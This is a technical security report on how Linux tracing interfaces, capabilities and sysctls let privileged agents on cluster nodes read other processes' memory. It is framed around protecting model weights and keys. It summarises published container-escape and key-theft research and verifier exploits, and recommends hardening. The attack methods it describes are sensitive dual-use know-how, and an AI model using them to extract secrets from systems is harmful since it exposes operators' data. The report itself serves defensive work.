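| Channel | What it can read | Does the attacker choose the address? | Data per event | What it leaves on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF program | Kernel memory and any process | Yes, and the program can calculate it while running | Up to 64 KiB in one perf-buffer record, with many reads per run | An entry in the list of loaded programs |
| Kprobe event in tracefs | Kernel memory and the current process | Yes, as a fixed address or a chain of pointers | About 4 KiB by default | A listed definition and counts of hits and misses |
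| Uprobe event in tracefs | The process that reached the probe | Yes, as a fixed address or a chain of pointers | Up to one page, usually 4 KiB | A listed definition, a count of hits and a breakpoint in the process's code |
| Perf stack sample | The stack of the running process | No, only the size and sometimes the moment | Just under 64 KiB | An open file descriptor and often a saved profile |
| Perf register sample | The registers of the running process | No, only the moment | 128 bytes for the general-purpose registers on 64-bit x86 | An open file descriptor and often a saved profile |

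Most of these signs disappear when the tracing stops. The tracefs file dynamic_events lists both kprobe and uprobe events, but deleting a probe removes it from the list. A probe created through perf_event_open does not appear there and is removed when its file descriptor closes. To detect past tracing, the operator needs an audit log of tracefs writes and perf_event_open calls, stored where root on the node cannot change it.

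The kernel's boot parameters also need checking, because an administrator can define kprobe events there, and these probes can be active before any security agent starts.

An operator who builds the kernel can remove the tracefs channel by leaving out kprobe and uprobe events, which are separate build options. Leaving out both also prevents eBPF programs from attaching to kprobes, uprobes and tracepoints, so few current tracing tools would work on the node. Perf's ordinary sampling, including its stack copies, does not depend on these options.

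### Which channels check access to the target

Linux also has three ordinary interfaces for reading another process's memory. The system call ptrace, which debuggers use, attaches to a process, usually stops it and reads its memory a word at a time. The system call process_vm_readv copies whole ranges without stopping the target. The file /proc/PID/mem presents the memory of the process numbered PID. All three let the caller choose any address and can copy far more at once than a probe event can. They are simpler than tracing for an attacker who can use them. But the kernel performs a ptrace access check, the permission check already described for process_vm_readv, before any of them gives access.

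Tracefs probes involve no such check. The function in *trace_uprobe.c* that creates a uprobe event looks up the file, confirms that it is a regular file, parses the definition and registers the probe. There is no target process to check at that point, because the probe names only a file, which processes may load later. The main barrier is write permission on tracefs, which only root has by default. Once in place, a probe reads from whichever process triggers it, as the eBPF helpers do.

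Before Linux 5.9, a process that used perf to monitor a specific process had to pass a ptrace access check, even if it held CAP_PERFMON. A 2020 patch, *perf/core*, removed this requirement for callers with CAP_PERFMON. The manual page describes the check as a feature of older versions, which is slightly misleading because it still applies to callers without the capability. Elver (2021), in *perf*, later moved the check into its own function.

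Monitoring every process on a processor involves no single target, so the kernel requires only CAP_PERFMON, CAP_SYS_ADMIN or a permissive perf_event_paranoid setting. Perf can restrict this monitoring to one container, but according to the manual page it is still a form of system-wide monitoring and may need the same extra permissions. An operator therefore cannot use this feature to let a team profile only its own container.

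Even where perf applies the check, it uses a weaker form than the other interfaces. The kernel distinguishes permission to read information about a process from permission to attach to it. Perf requires only the first, while ptrace, process_vm_readv and /proc/PID/mem require the second. Yama, an LSM that many distributions enable, restricts only attaching. With Yama enabled, a process may be unable to read the memory of another process run by the same user through those three interfaces, but still able to sample its stack with perf. Operators who rely on Yama to separate a key-handling process from other programs under the same account should run that process under a separate account.

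The 2020 change also helps defenders. Previously, a profiler that monitored other users' processes one at a time needed CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which also allowed it to read all of their memory directly. Since Linux 5.9, it needs only CAP_PERFMON. Without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a compromised profiler can still copy other users' stacks and registers, but it can't use process_vm_readv to read the rest of their memory. However, the kernel documentation's example for setting up a group of perf users still grants both capabilities, so an operator who copies it gives the tool more privilege than it needs.

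## Tracing agents on shared clusters and attacks that used their privileges

On many clusters, every node already runs an agent with enough privilege to use these channels. Operators usually install it through Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a setting called a DaemonSet makes it run one copy of a pod on each node. The agent's supplier normally provides an installation file that sets up the DaemonSet and specifies the pod's privileges.

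By default, a container has few capabilities and can access only its own processes, files and network interfaces. An installation file can relax these limits by adding individual capabilities or exposing the host's processes or directories to the container. It can also make the container "privileged", which grants every capability and lifts most of the other default restrictions.

### What the agents ask for

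Tetragon is a security agent that watches for suspicious behaviour on a node and can block it. In version 1.3.0, its *Helm chart*, the package of default installation settings, makes the agent's container privileged and puts it on the host's network.

Profilers run with similar access. Grafana's *OpenTelemetry eBPF profiler* gives an installation file for a profiler that samples the stack of every process on the host 97 times a second. The profiler runs in a privileged container with access to the host's processes and read-only access to the host's /proc and /sys/kernel directories. Read-only access stops the profiler from changing files there, but it does not limit what the profiler's eBPF programs can read. Grafana considers this set-up suitable for development and testing and advises evaluating it carefully before using it in production.

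These profilers routinely read process memory to unwind stacks inside the kernel, though they send on function addresses instead of raw stack copies. But anyone who takes over the profiler can load a different eBPF program with the same privileges.

Dash0, a monitoring company, notes that its profiling agent can access every process visible from the node, including those outside the groups of pods that Dash0 monitors. Limiting monitoring to certain teams therefore doesn't limit what the agent could read. Parca's *Security* states that Parca Agent, an open-source profiler, must run as root or with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The installation file in Polar Signals' *Setup collection using Kubernetes* puts a similar profiler in a group where Kubernetes permits privileged pods.

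Some vendors have moved away from privileged containers. Cilium manages the network connections between pods. A copy of its installation settings published by Distrust turns privileged mode off and lists each capability with a reason, but the list still includes CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Sysdig's *Manage Host Shield Privileges* recommends turning privileged mode off for the company's security agent, which has supported this since version 14.6.0.

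OpenTelemetry's eBPF Instrumentation (OBI) records the requests that applications handle. *OBI security, permissions, and capabilities* lists the capabilities each OBI feature needs, so that operators can avoid running it as root. However, OpenTelemetry's *Deploy OBI in Kubernetes* specifies a privileged container and says the narrower alternative may not work everywhere. Red Hat's network agent needs only four capabilities. Red Hat's *Agent*, a development ticket, said the documentation did not explain why the agent needed each capability or what would fail without it.

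| Agent | Main use | Privileges and host access | Main eBPF programs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetragon 1.3.0 | Security monitoring | Privileged container, host network, host /proc | Kprobes, uprobes, tracepoints, LSM hooks | Tetragon |
| OpenTelemetry eBPF profiler | CPU profiling | Privileged container, host processes, /proc and /sys/kernel | Timed stack samples | Grafana |
| Dash0's profiling agent | CPU profiling | Root, privileged container, host processes, /proc and /sys | Timed stack samples | Dash0 |
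| Parca Agent | CPU profiling | Root or CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Timed stack samples | Parca |
| OBI | Application and network monitoring | Privileged container, or CAP_SYS_ADMIN on some installations | Kprobes, uprobes, packet programs | OpenTelemetry |
| Cilium | Networking | CAP_SYS_ADMIN, CAP_NET_ADMIN and others, without privileged mode | Packet programs | Distrust |
| Red Hat network agent | Network monitoring | CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON, CAP_NET_ADMIN, CAP_SYS_RESOURCE | Mostly packet programs | Red Hat |

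Every agent in the table has either CAP_SYS_ADMIN or both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. Either option is normally enough to load an eBPF program that reads any process's memory, so even agents that only need to handle packets can normally do this. Turning off privileged mode does not by itself stop these reads, but it is still worthwhile because it removes other powers, such as loading kernel modules.

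According to the OpenTelemetry documentation, OBI can collect network metrics through a socket filter with only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_RAW, which do not allow tracing programs. Its application monitoring also needs CAP_PERFMON and CAP_SYS_PTRACE. It used to need CAP_SYS_ADMIN on systems with strict perf settings, but since version 0.14.0 OBI can attach most probes through tracefs instead.

These agents usually run on GPU nodes too. Operators often put a marker called a taint on GPU nodes so that Kubernetes keeps ordinary pods off them. The installation files for Tetragon and the OpenTelemetry profiler both include a setting that ignores all taints. This makes sense for software meant to monitor the whole cluster, but unless the operator changes the setting, the agent also runs on the machines that hold the weights.

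### Ways to take over an agent

Kubernetes lets authorised users run commands inside an existing pod, and Cilium warns that this defeats Linux's separation between containers if the cluster does not restrict it. An attacker who has this permission for a tracing agent's pod can use the agent's privileges without breaking into its program.

An attacker can also misuse the agent's configuration. Tetragon's tracing policies specify which functions to probe and which arguments to record. If an argument is a buffer, Tetragon can record its contents. Someone who can write policies for the whole cluster can therefore use Tetragon to copy data from processes on every node without holding any Linux capabilities themselves.

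Tetragon's *Threat Model* describes the agent as a high-value target and ranks attackers by the harm they could do. It gives the highest rating, critical, to an attacker who controls the Kubernetes API server, because that attacker can change policies across the cluster. It rates an attacker with limited access to the host as high, and a compromised application as medium because its main option is to flood Tetragon with events. An attacker on the network rates between low and medium. The ranking omits an attacker with root on the node, and the document says no local control is reliable against one.

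The threat model mostly covers attackers who blind or mislead Tetragon. It covers attackers who use Tetragon to read secrets from applications much less, though that threat matters more on a node that holds weights. It recommends restricting who can write policies, which helps against both.

It also advises against accepting commands over a network port without strong authentication, and recommends a socket file with restricted permissions instead. Version 1.3.0 of the Helm chart listened on a local network port by default. The agent shares the host's network, so other programs on that network could try to connect to it. Later versions may have changed this default, so operators should check the setting.

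Suppliers can make malicious updates easier to detect. Parca makes its builds reproducible, so anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the released program byte for byte. This exposes code that an attacker adds during the build, but not malicious code already in the published source.

The eBPF Foundation commissioned a threat model from the security company ControlPlane that examines how organisations should deploy eBPF. The foundation published it with a separate audit of the verifier by NCC Group (Brown, 2024, *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*).

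### The cross-container study of 2023

He, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of these privileges in *Cross Container Attacks*. They assumed an attacker who could run code in a container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN and access to the system call that loads eBPF programs. The usual container protections remained on, and the attacks needed no kernel flaw.

They found that tracing programs loaded in a container also run for processes in other containers and on the host. Packet programs could attach only to the container's own network interfaces. An attacker could also place uprobes only within the container, because placing one requires the target program's file. A tracing agent with access to the host's processes and /proc can place them in other containers too, because it can reach those containers' files through /proc.

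The study's method of stealing data relied on the system call that reads files. The eBPF program noted when a process opened a sensitive file. When the process finished reading from that file, the process's buffer held the contents, and the program copied them into a map. One example in the study was a private key that OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, reads from a file. The same method could steal the tokens that pods use to identify themselves to Kubernetes.

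They judged that dumping the memory of an unfamiliar process was impractical because reads would fail on absent pages. This was more persuasive at the time, since the 11 coding platforms they examined ran kernels from 4.18 to 5.13, all older than the helper that can fetch absent pages from any process. Even then, a key in use was rarely on an absent page, so this limit seldom protected it.

The researchers examined 24 online services that let users run code. All eight services for automated building and testing, and all five online compilers, blocked the system call. Of the other 11, which offered notebooks or programming courses, five allowed eBPF tracing: Google Colab, JetBrains Datalore, Gradient, LanQiao and EduCoder. On all five, the researchers escaped from their containers and gained control of the host.

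LanQiao and EduCoder ran different users' containers on one kernel, so an attacker there could also reach other users' data. The researchers tested both in environments the providers supplied. EduCoder had given CAP_SYS_ADMIN to every container because a few courses, such as databases and eBPF, needed extra privileges. Colab, Datalore and Gradient gave each user a separate virtual machine, and the escape went no further than that machine.

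The escapes depended on writing to the memory of other processes, for example to insert a command into a script that the host was about to run. The helper for writing requires the broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege, whereas CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON are enough for reading. The five successful escapes therefore show how many services had granted CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but not how many would have let an attacker read memory.

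The study also looked at what an attacker could do after taking over one node of a Kubernetes cluster. It used clusters of five worker nodes with the default settings of four cloud providers and counted the pods whose tokens would let an attacker affect other nodes. Alibaba's cluster had 30 such pods out of 58, Amazon's 5 out of 12, Microsoft's 3 out of 31 and Google's none out of 28. An attacker could take over the whole Alibaba cluster from any of its nodes.

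To estimate how often containers are given enough access to load eBPF tracing programs, the researchers searched the documentation of 343,068 active projects on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. In 8,766 of them, or 2.56%, the suggested command granted this access. About half of these commands used privileged mode. Most of the rest exposed the control socket of Docker, the software that runs the containers, and a container can use that socket to create a privileged one. The figure counts instructions to users, so it does not measure how many running containers had this access. The data was collected in 2020, but samples from March 2023 gave similar shares of 3% and 3.7%.

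None of the four cloud providers' security products detected an eBPF program reading, hijacking or killing processes in another container, although Alibaba's did warn that a suspicious eBPF process had started. An eBPF program could also interfere with the products themselves, for instance by stopping their events from reaching the software that analyses them.

All five platforms confirmed the escapes. LanQiao, EduCoder and Gradient restricted eBPF. Google did the same for its Cloud Shell, which the researchers had also broken out of. Colab and Datalore took no action because they already assumed users might take full control of their own virtual machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba confirmed the problem in their Kubernetes services and planned to remove the pods with excessive permissions.

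He and colleagues also proposed a kernel change called CapBits. The kernel's present rules check only who loads an eBPF program. Under CapBits, each process would also have one set of bits for the eBPF features it may use and another for the features that others may use on it. A process holding a key could then refuse eBPF tracing, even by an approved agent. The design covers only eBPF, so ordinary tracefs probes and perf samples would need similar checks.

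### A test on a 5G network

Three years later, the same kind of attack worked on a much newer kernel. In *Vulnerability Analysis of eBPF-enabled Containerized Deployments of 5G Core Networks*, Deshpande and Bera (2026) built a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network, from open-source software. They ran its components in Docker containers on one machine with Ubuntu 24.04 and Linux 6.14, and kept the default security settings.

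Two of the containers forwarded subscribers' data, using eBPF to process packets faster, and had CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_NET_ADMIN. The researchers assumed that one of these two was malicious, either as supplied or because an attacker had later taken it over, and tried four attacks from it.

- **Observation:** An eBPF program listed processes in other containers, including components of the 5G core.
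- **Denial of service:** A program killed Falco, a security monitor in another container. The researchers explain that the same method could keep killing the core's own components whenever Kubernetes restarted them.
- **Information theft:** A program copied SSH keys while another container was logging in to a remote machine. The login finished normally.
- **Command injection:** A program replaced the contents of a harmless script as the host read it, so that the host ran the attacker's commands.

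The theft used the 2023 study's method, copying each file's contents just after a process read them. The researchers say it could also obtain the keys that authenticate subscribers to the network, but the stolen data they show are SSH keys.

This small laboratory test mainly shows how a privilege granted for one purpose can serve another. The container needed eBPF only to forward packets, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN also let it trace every process on the machine. An attacker who took over a networking agent on an AI cluster could use its privileges in the same way.

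### Malware that uses packet filters

Reports of "BPF malware" often concern programs that look only at network traffic. *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel* (Rosucci, 2025) includes BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor that attackers have used in real intrusions, among eBPF's security risks. BPFDoor uses the older packet filter that eBPF is named after to wait for a packet with a particular pattern, then gives the attacker access to the machine. This avoids opening its own network port, which a scan might find.

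BPFDoor shows that attackers are willing to use the kernel's filtering features to hide, but it is not evidence that they steal keys through tracing, because its filter cannot read another process's memory. The evidence for that is the two studies above and earlier demonstrations by security researchers. He et al. trace the public discussion of eBPF malware to a 2019 talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, followed in later years by several demonstrations of rootkits (malware that hides deep in the system).

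Neither the two studies nor BPFDoor involved the theft of model weights. A victim could easily miss such a theft, because the kernel does not log individual reads and none of the cloud security products tested in 2023 detected them. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that such thefts do not happen.

Research on eBPF has also paid little attention to this problem. Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis (2026), in *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms*, reviewed 54 studies of eBPF as a security tool and found that 52 did not address the security of eBPF itself. They identified the safe sharing of eBPF between tenants as one of the main gaps.

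### How far this applies to AI clusters

Containers on an AI cluster node also share a kernel, so the basic conditions are the same. Neither study depended on what the target program was for. The main differences are how an AI job receives its secrets and who shares its node.

The method in both studies should work with little change on a job that reads its decryption key from a file. Many jobs instead get the key from a key-management service over an encrypted connection, so the data they read from the network is ciphertext, and the key appears in memory only after a library has decrypted the message. To copy the key, an attacker would have to probe that library or the loading program, or find the key's address some other way. This would be difficult for a hostile container without access to other containers' files, but a compromised agent with access to the host could place the probe.

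Such a job may still keep a token in a file to prove its identity to the key-management service. An attacker who copies the token could request the key directly, without searching memory for it. The operator can make this harder by having the service issue short-lived tokens and accept requests only from the expected machine. The machine restriction does not help if the attacker sends the request from that machine.

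The methods in these studies are less certain to work on weights. If the kernel decrypts the disk, a read returns plaintext weights, and an eBPF program could copy them piece by piece. But some loading programs map the weight file into memory instead of reading it, so there is no read to intercept. The files copied in both studies were small, so the results do not show how quickly an attacker could copy many gigabytes or whether anyone would notice.

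Operators also often give a whole node to a single training job. A hostile customer then has no neighbour whose memory it could read, so the attacks between users that He and colleagues demonstrated on LanQiao and EduCoder do not apply. The operator's own agents still run on the node, usually with the same privileges as on every other node. On such a cluster, the agents and the people who can configure them deserve more attention than other customers' containers.

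## Capabilities and sysctls that decide who may trace

Before Linux 5.8, released in August 2020, a tracing agent generally needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also lets a process mount file systems and do many other things that tracing doesn't require. Linux 5.8 added the narrower CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. Two sysctls determine what processes without these capabilities may do, and ordinary file permissions control access to tracefs.

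### What each capability allows

Budankov (2020), in *[PATCH 05/60] capabilities*, proposed CAP_PERFMON so that an attacker who took over a monitoring tool would not get the other powers of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. CAP_BPF followed within weeks. Starovoitov (2020), in *[PATCH v7 bpf-next 0/3] Introduce CAP_BPF*, wanted CAP_BPF to stop programs that use eBPF from interfering with one another, keep network programs away from kernel memory, and let fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, reach all of the verifier's code.

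CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes both capabilities, so that older software keeps working. The table shows what a process can read with each combination.

| Capabilities held | What they allow | Process memory within reach |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_BPF | Maps and a few simple network programs | None, by design |
| CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN | Network programs | None, by design |
| CAP_PERFMON | Perf sampling of the whole machine, kprobes through perf | Stacks and registers of any process |
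| CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Tracing programs as well | Any process's memory, and kernel memory |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All of the above, uprobes through perf, a list of every loaded eBPF program | The same, and it can also write to process memory |

In the kernel change *bpf, capability*, Starovoitov calls CAP_PERFMON the "least secure" of the capabilities involved and CAP_BPF "harmless on its own". CAP_PERFMON switches off the verifier's defences against speculative-execution attacks, which infer the contents of memory from side effects such as timing. In *bpf*, Starovoitov reasons that such an attack is roughly equivalent to reading kernel memory, which a process with CAP_PERFMON may do anyway.

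Some network programs need CAP_PERFMON as well as CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN. For example, a program may calculate a packet's length by subtracting its start address from its end address, which the verifier treats as leaking an address. Starovoitov hoped the verifier would come to handle such cases better. Before granting CAP_PERFMON to a network agent, an operator should ask the supplier which program needs it and whether a small rewrite would avoid it.

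Because the kernel checks these capabilities when a process loads a program, removing CAP_BPF from a running agent does not stop the programs it has already loaded. An agent can therefore protect itself by loading and attaching a fixed set of programs at startup and then dropping both capabilities. An attacker who later takes over the agent can read whatever those programs collect but cannot load new ones to collect anything else. This does not suit agents that add probes while running, as Tetragon does when its policies change.

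Only a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can list every eBPF program on the machine and access programs that others loaded. Two agents with CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN therefore cannot remove each other's firewalls. For the same reason, a security tool that checks for unexpected eBPF programs needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which makes the tool another valuable target.

### Unprivileged eBPF

The sysctl kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled controls whether a process with neither CAP_BPF nor CAP_SYS_ADMIN may use the bpf system call, which loads eBPF programs and creates maps. The Linux kernel documentation lists three values for it.

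| Value | Unprivileged use of the bpf system call | Can an administrator change it back? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allowed | Yes |
| 1 | Blocked | Only by rebooting |
| 2 | Blocked | Yes |

Borkmann added value 2 later than the others, in *bpf*, along with a build option that makes it the default, so that distributions could switch unprivileged eBPF off and administrators could still switch it back on. Ubuntu adopted the option in 2021 with patches by Cascardo, who checked that root could still use eBPF and re-enable it for others (quoted in *ACK/Cmnt*). The kernel's own build configuration has used the same default since Linux 5.16. Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux also block unprivileged use by default.

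Value 1 is the better choice on an AI cluster, since ordinary users there rarely have a reason to load eBPF programs. Neither value does much to restrict the helpers that read process memory, because unprivileged programs could never call them. When the setting is 0, an unprivileged user can load only two kinds of program, both for filtering network traffic, and create a few basic types of map. The main reason to block these programs is to keep unprivileged users from reaching bugs in the verifier.

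### Verifier bugs as a route to memory

At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used one such bug to go from an ordinary user account to root, and won $30,000. *CVE-2020-8835* (Paul, 2020) explains that the verifier tracks the smallest and largest value that each 64-bit register could hold. When a program compared only the lower 32 bits of a register, the verifier looked at the lower 32 bits of those two limits. If they were equal, it wrongly assumed that every value in between had the same lower 32 bits.

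That is false, because if the limits are 1 and 2³² + 1, both lower halves are 1 but the register could hold 2. The verifier was then wrong about a value the program could use to calculate an address, which let Paul read and write kernel memory outside the program's bounds. An extra runtime check in the kernel did not stop him because it limited each step of the calculation separately, and the steps together went too far. Kernel developers fixed the bug on 30 March 2020. Until then, setting the sysctl would have stopped the attack by preventing ordinary users from loading the program.

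The eBPF verifier grew from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024, according to *SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024). *SafeBPF* also found that 28 of the 41 eBPF vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2023 concerned memory safety.

Developers were still finding such bugs in September 2026. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), a digest of kernel changes, lists 26 changes from 6 and 7 September that closed several kinds of verifier bypass. In one, comparing two pointers could cause the verifier to stop treating one of them as possibly null. In another, the verifier let a program store an arbitrary number in a map field meant for a kernel pointer. The digest describes the bypasses as open to unprivileged programs, which is probably too broad, because a map with such a field needs type information that only a process with CAP_BPF can load.

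The sysctl does not restrict a process that holds CAP_BPF, and such a process can use more of the verifier than an unprivileged one, including its support for loops, function calls and much larger programs. CAP_BPF alone is therefore harmless only if the verifier is correct. An attacker who takes over a network agent without CAP_PERFMON could still reach process memory through a verifier bug, so the operator has to keep the kernel updated as well as limit the agent's capabilities.

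Lim and Han object that blocking unprivileged eBPF can backfire, because people who want to use it in a container run the container with more privilege instead. Their evidence is anecdotal, though the installation files of many tracing agents are consistent with it. Their alternative is to confine each eBPF program's memory accesses while it runs, which slowed their application benchmarks by at most 4%. This would limit the damage from many verifier bugs, but it would not stop a helper that legitimately reads process memory. They say containers should not have access to bpf_probe_read_user at all.

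### Perf and its paranoid levels

The sysctl kernel.perf_event_paranoid sets what users without CAP_PERFMON may monitor with perf. Each level keeps the restrictions of the levels below it.

| Value | What a user without CAP_PERFMON can monitor | Whose stacks and registers they can sample |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Almost everything on the machine | Any process |
| 0 | The whole machine, without raw tracepoints or function tracing | Any process |
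| 1 | Individual processes, including kernel code that runs for them | Processes that the user may inspect |
| 2 (kernel default) | Individual processes, in user space only | Processes that the user may inspect |
| 3 (Debian) | Nothing | None |
| 4 (Ubuntu) | Nothing | None |

Raising the setting from 0 to 1 matters most for protecting other users' memory, because it stops unprivileged users from sampling the whole machine. Raising it from 1 to 2 hides kernel activity but leaves the same user stacks readable. At either level, users can normally still sample their own processes, so a job may be able to sample the stack of another job running under the same account, unless something else, such as a container's system-call filter, prevents it.

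Levels 3 and 4 are not part of the standard kernel. Hutchings (2016) wrote level 3 for Debian in *security,perf*, basing it on a similar feature in grsecurity, a set of security patches for Linux. In *Provide kernel.perf_event_paranoid sysctl level 3*, Cook asked Ubuntu to adopt it the same year because perf gives attackers a lot of kernel code in which to find flaws. The same concern led distributions to block unprivileged eBPF. Ubuntu's current kernels apply the complete ban at level 4.

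Hutchings's patch predates CAP_PERFMON by four years, so its stricter level requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Ubuntu's version did too until recently, as Pellizzer (2025), in *[SRU][J/N/P/Q/Unstable][PATCH 1/1] UBUNTU*, pointed out. In Pellizzer's test, a program with CAP_PERFMON at level 4 could not even count its own processor cycles. An operator who chose the strictest setting therefore had to give profilers CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which lets them do far more damage than CAP_PERFMON would.

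Pellizzer's November 2025 fix makes the kernel accept CAP_PERFMON. He proposed it for four Ubuntu releases and the development kernel, and *APPLIED[U]: Re* records that maintainers applied it to the development kernel. Operators of older Ubuntu or Debian kernels should test a profiler with CAP_PERFMON alone before concluding that it needs more. If the profiler fails, level 2 with CAP_PERFMON may be safer than level 3 or 4 with CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

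Engineers who need to profile other users' processes can also get the capability by running an executable that has it attached. Starovoitov warned against attaching capabilities to general-purpose eBPF tools, because any user could then read kernel secrets. For the perf tool, the Linux kernel documentation suggests letting only members of a chosen group run the executable. It also describes a shell that group members start through sudo, which gives them only CAP_PERFMON. The shell is preferable because it leaves out CAP_SYS_PTRACE. With either method, every member of the group can sample the stack of every process on the machine, so the group should be small.

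### Who can write to tracefs

File permissions, rather than the new capabilities or the two sysctls, control access to tracefs. An administrator can change the permissions to let a group of engineers trace without sudo, but anyone in the group can then use kprobes to read memory, whatever capabilities they hold.

The same applies to containers. In many containers, root has the same user ID as root on the host, but fewer capabilities. If the operator also mounts the host's tracefs as writable in such a container, file permissions let root define probes even with none of the capabilities in the table above. Checking only a container's capabilities would miss this, so the check should include mounted host directories.

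In the 2019 discussion *[PATCH bpf-next] bpf, capabilities*, kernel developers considered a capability called CAP_TRACING that would give full access to tracefs, including kprobes that read kernel memory. One participant thought that an attacker with this capability would have some trouble becoming root, especially without being able to read the memory of programs such as sshd, which handles remote logins. Another replied that the capability would include the kprobes that read memory. Linux never adopted CAP_TRACING.

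### Delegating eBPF with tokens

If a container has its own user namespace, its root user's capabilities apply only inside that namespace. CAP_BPF held there normally does not allow loading eBPF programs, because the kernel requires the capability on the host. BPF tokens, available since Linux 6.9, let an operator make an exception without giving the container any capabilities on the host.

The operator mounts a special file system for the container and lists the bpf commands, map types, program types and attachment types that the container may use. A process in the container creates a token from this file system and passes it to the kernel when loading a program. The kernel checks that the token allows the request and that the process has the usual capabilities in its own namespace, such as CAP_PERFMON for a tracing program.

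A token can therefore allow a container to load network programs but not tracing programs. This is an improvement for a network agent that would otherwise hold CAP_BPF on the host. A token is much less useful for tracing because it can't restrict tracing programs to the container's own processes. Once the token permits these programs and the process loading them has CAP_PERFMON in its namespace, they can read any process on the machine.

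Tokens apply only to the bpf system call, so they do not give the container access to perf sampling or tracefs. Verifier bugs remain a risk even when a token permits only network programs.

### Uprobes that could damage a program

Budankov introduced CAP_PERFMON and let its holders create kprobes and uprobes through perf (*[tip*, Budankov, 2020). The capability was meant for observation, but a uprobe writes a breakpoint into a program's code.

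In July 2025, Horn showed in *uprobes are destructive but exposed by perf under CAP_PERFMON* that a uprobe set through perf could change what the target program does. x86 instructions vary in length, and the kernel checked only that the bytes at the chosen position could be read as a valid instruction, so the breakpoint could land in the middle of a longer one. In Horn's test, the breakpoint overwrote part of a number stored inside an instruction, and the program kept running with the wrong number. He thought an attacker could probably use the same method to gain more privileges.

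According to NVD's *CVE-2025-38466*, Mark Rutland noted a related problem on processors such as Arm's, where programs can mix data with their instructions and the kernel can wrongly treat that data as an instruction. Horn suggested requiring CAP_SYS_ADMIN again unless the kernel could prove that a breakpoint would not break its target. He expected this to be harder to prove than it is for kprobes, because the kernel can at least locate the start of its own functions.

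Zijlstra wrote the fix the next day (*[tip*, 2025). It changes one line so that opening a uprobe through perf requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. NVD lists kernels from 5.8 onwards as affected. The fix is in 5.10.240, 5.15.189, 6.1.146, 6.6.99, 6.12.39 and 6.15.7, and in later releases of each series.

The fix also makes it harder to steal a key with CAP_PERFMON alone, because an attacker can no longer use a uprobe to sample a process at the moment it calls a cryptographic function. The attacker can still use regular samples and kprobes.

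The fix also means that defenders' tools now need CAP_SYS_ADMIN to create uprobes through perf, so some operators will give their agents more privilege than before. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can modify other processes in several ways, including the one that Horn reported. The change therefore helps most on nodes whose agents don't need uprobes.

### Memory reads with CAP_BPF alone

The older read helpers require CAP_PERFMON, but the kernel registered the dynptr kfuncs in a common set that needed only CAP_BPF. In June 2026, Gui (2026), in *[PATCH bpf 0/2] bpf* tested four of these kfuncs, covering user and kernel memory with and without string handling. Programs that called them loaded with CAP_BPF but without CAP_PERFMON.

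This contradicted the rule from 2020 that CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN give network programs access only to packets. A network agent with those two capabilities could have read kernel memory and, through the direct map, the memory of other processes. Gui's patch, *[PATCH bpf 1/2] bpf* (Gui, 2026), would have made the kernel refuse these kfuncs to programs without CAP_PERFMON. Gui did not present the gap as a vulnerability, since using it already required a privileged process.

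Starovoitov rejected it the same day, writing "It's fine as-is. Won't fix." He gave no reason. In 2022 he had closed a similar gap himself, making the kernel require CAP_PERFMON for network programs to reach kernel memory through certain kfuncs. Zhu's restriction of another helper that year followed the same rule. The rejection could be defended by arguing that anyone trusted to load eBPF programs is trusted with the machine, but Starovoitov had not described CAP_BPF that way in 2020.

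According to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline update* (2026), kernel changes merged three months later, on 24 and 25 September, added a flag that marks a kfunc as requiring CAP_PERFMON. Developers applied it to the memory-reading kfuncs, including bpf_rdonly_cast, which Gui's patch had not covered.

Operators who rely on the difference between CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON should check whether their kernel includes these changes, particularly on version 6.16 or later. The flag makes the rule easier to apply to new functions, but developers still have to remember to set it. Operators can check for a missing flag after a kernel update by trying to load, with CAP_BPF alone, a separate program for each read function.

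### Root and agents that already have the capabilities

An agent with CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON can read any process's memory regardless of how either sysctl is set. For most tracing agents, the useful decision is therefore whether to grant those capabilities.

Root on the host can loosen all of these settings while the machine is running, except unprivileged_bpf_disabled when it is set to 1. That value restricts only processes that lack the capabilities, which root has by default, so a malicious administrator would not need to change it.

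## Kernel lockdown and what it leaves readable

Kernel lockdown limits what even root can do to the running kernel, and root cannot lift it without rebooting. It can therefore restrain a malicious administrator in a way that capabilities and most sysctls cannot. Lockdown protects the kernel's memory but does not protect process memory, so even at the stricter of its two levels, an eBPF program can still call bpf_probe_read_user to read a process's memory.

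### A barrier between root and the kernel

Matthew Garrett worked on the lockdown patches for seven years and explained the need for them in a 2020 post on his blog, mjg59. Root had always been able to change the running kernel, for example by loading a module or writing to /dev/mem, which gives access to physical memory. Few people minded until Secure Boot became common. Under Secure Boot, the firmware starts only signed boot software, which starts only a signed kernel. That protects much less if root can then patch the kernel in memory and repeat the patch at every boot.

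The first level, integrity, closes the interfaces that let root modify the kernel. The second, confidentiality, also stops root from reading kernel memory, which may hold secrets such as signing keys. Linux had no good way to mark which parts hold secrets, so confidentiality is meant to block access to all of kernel memory.

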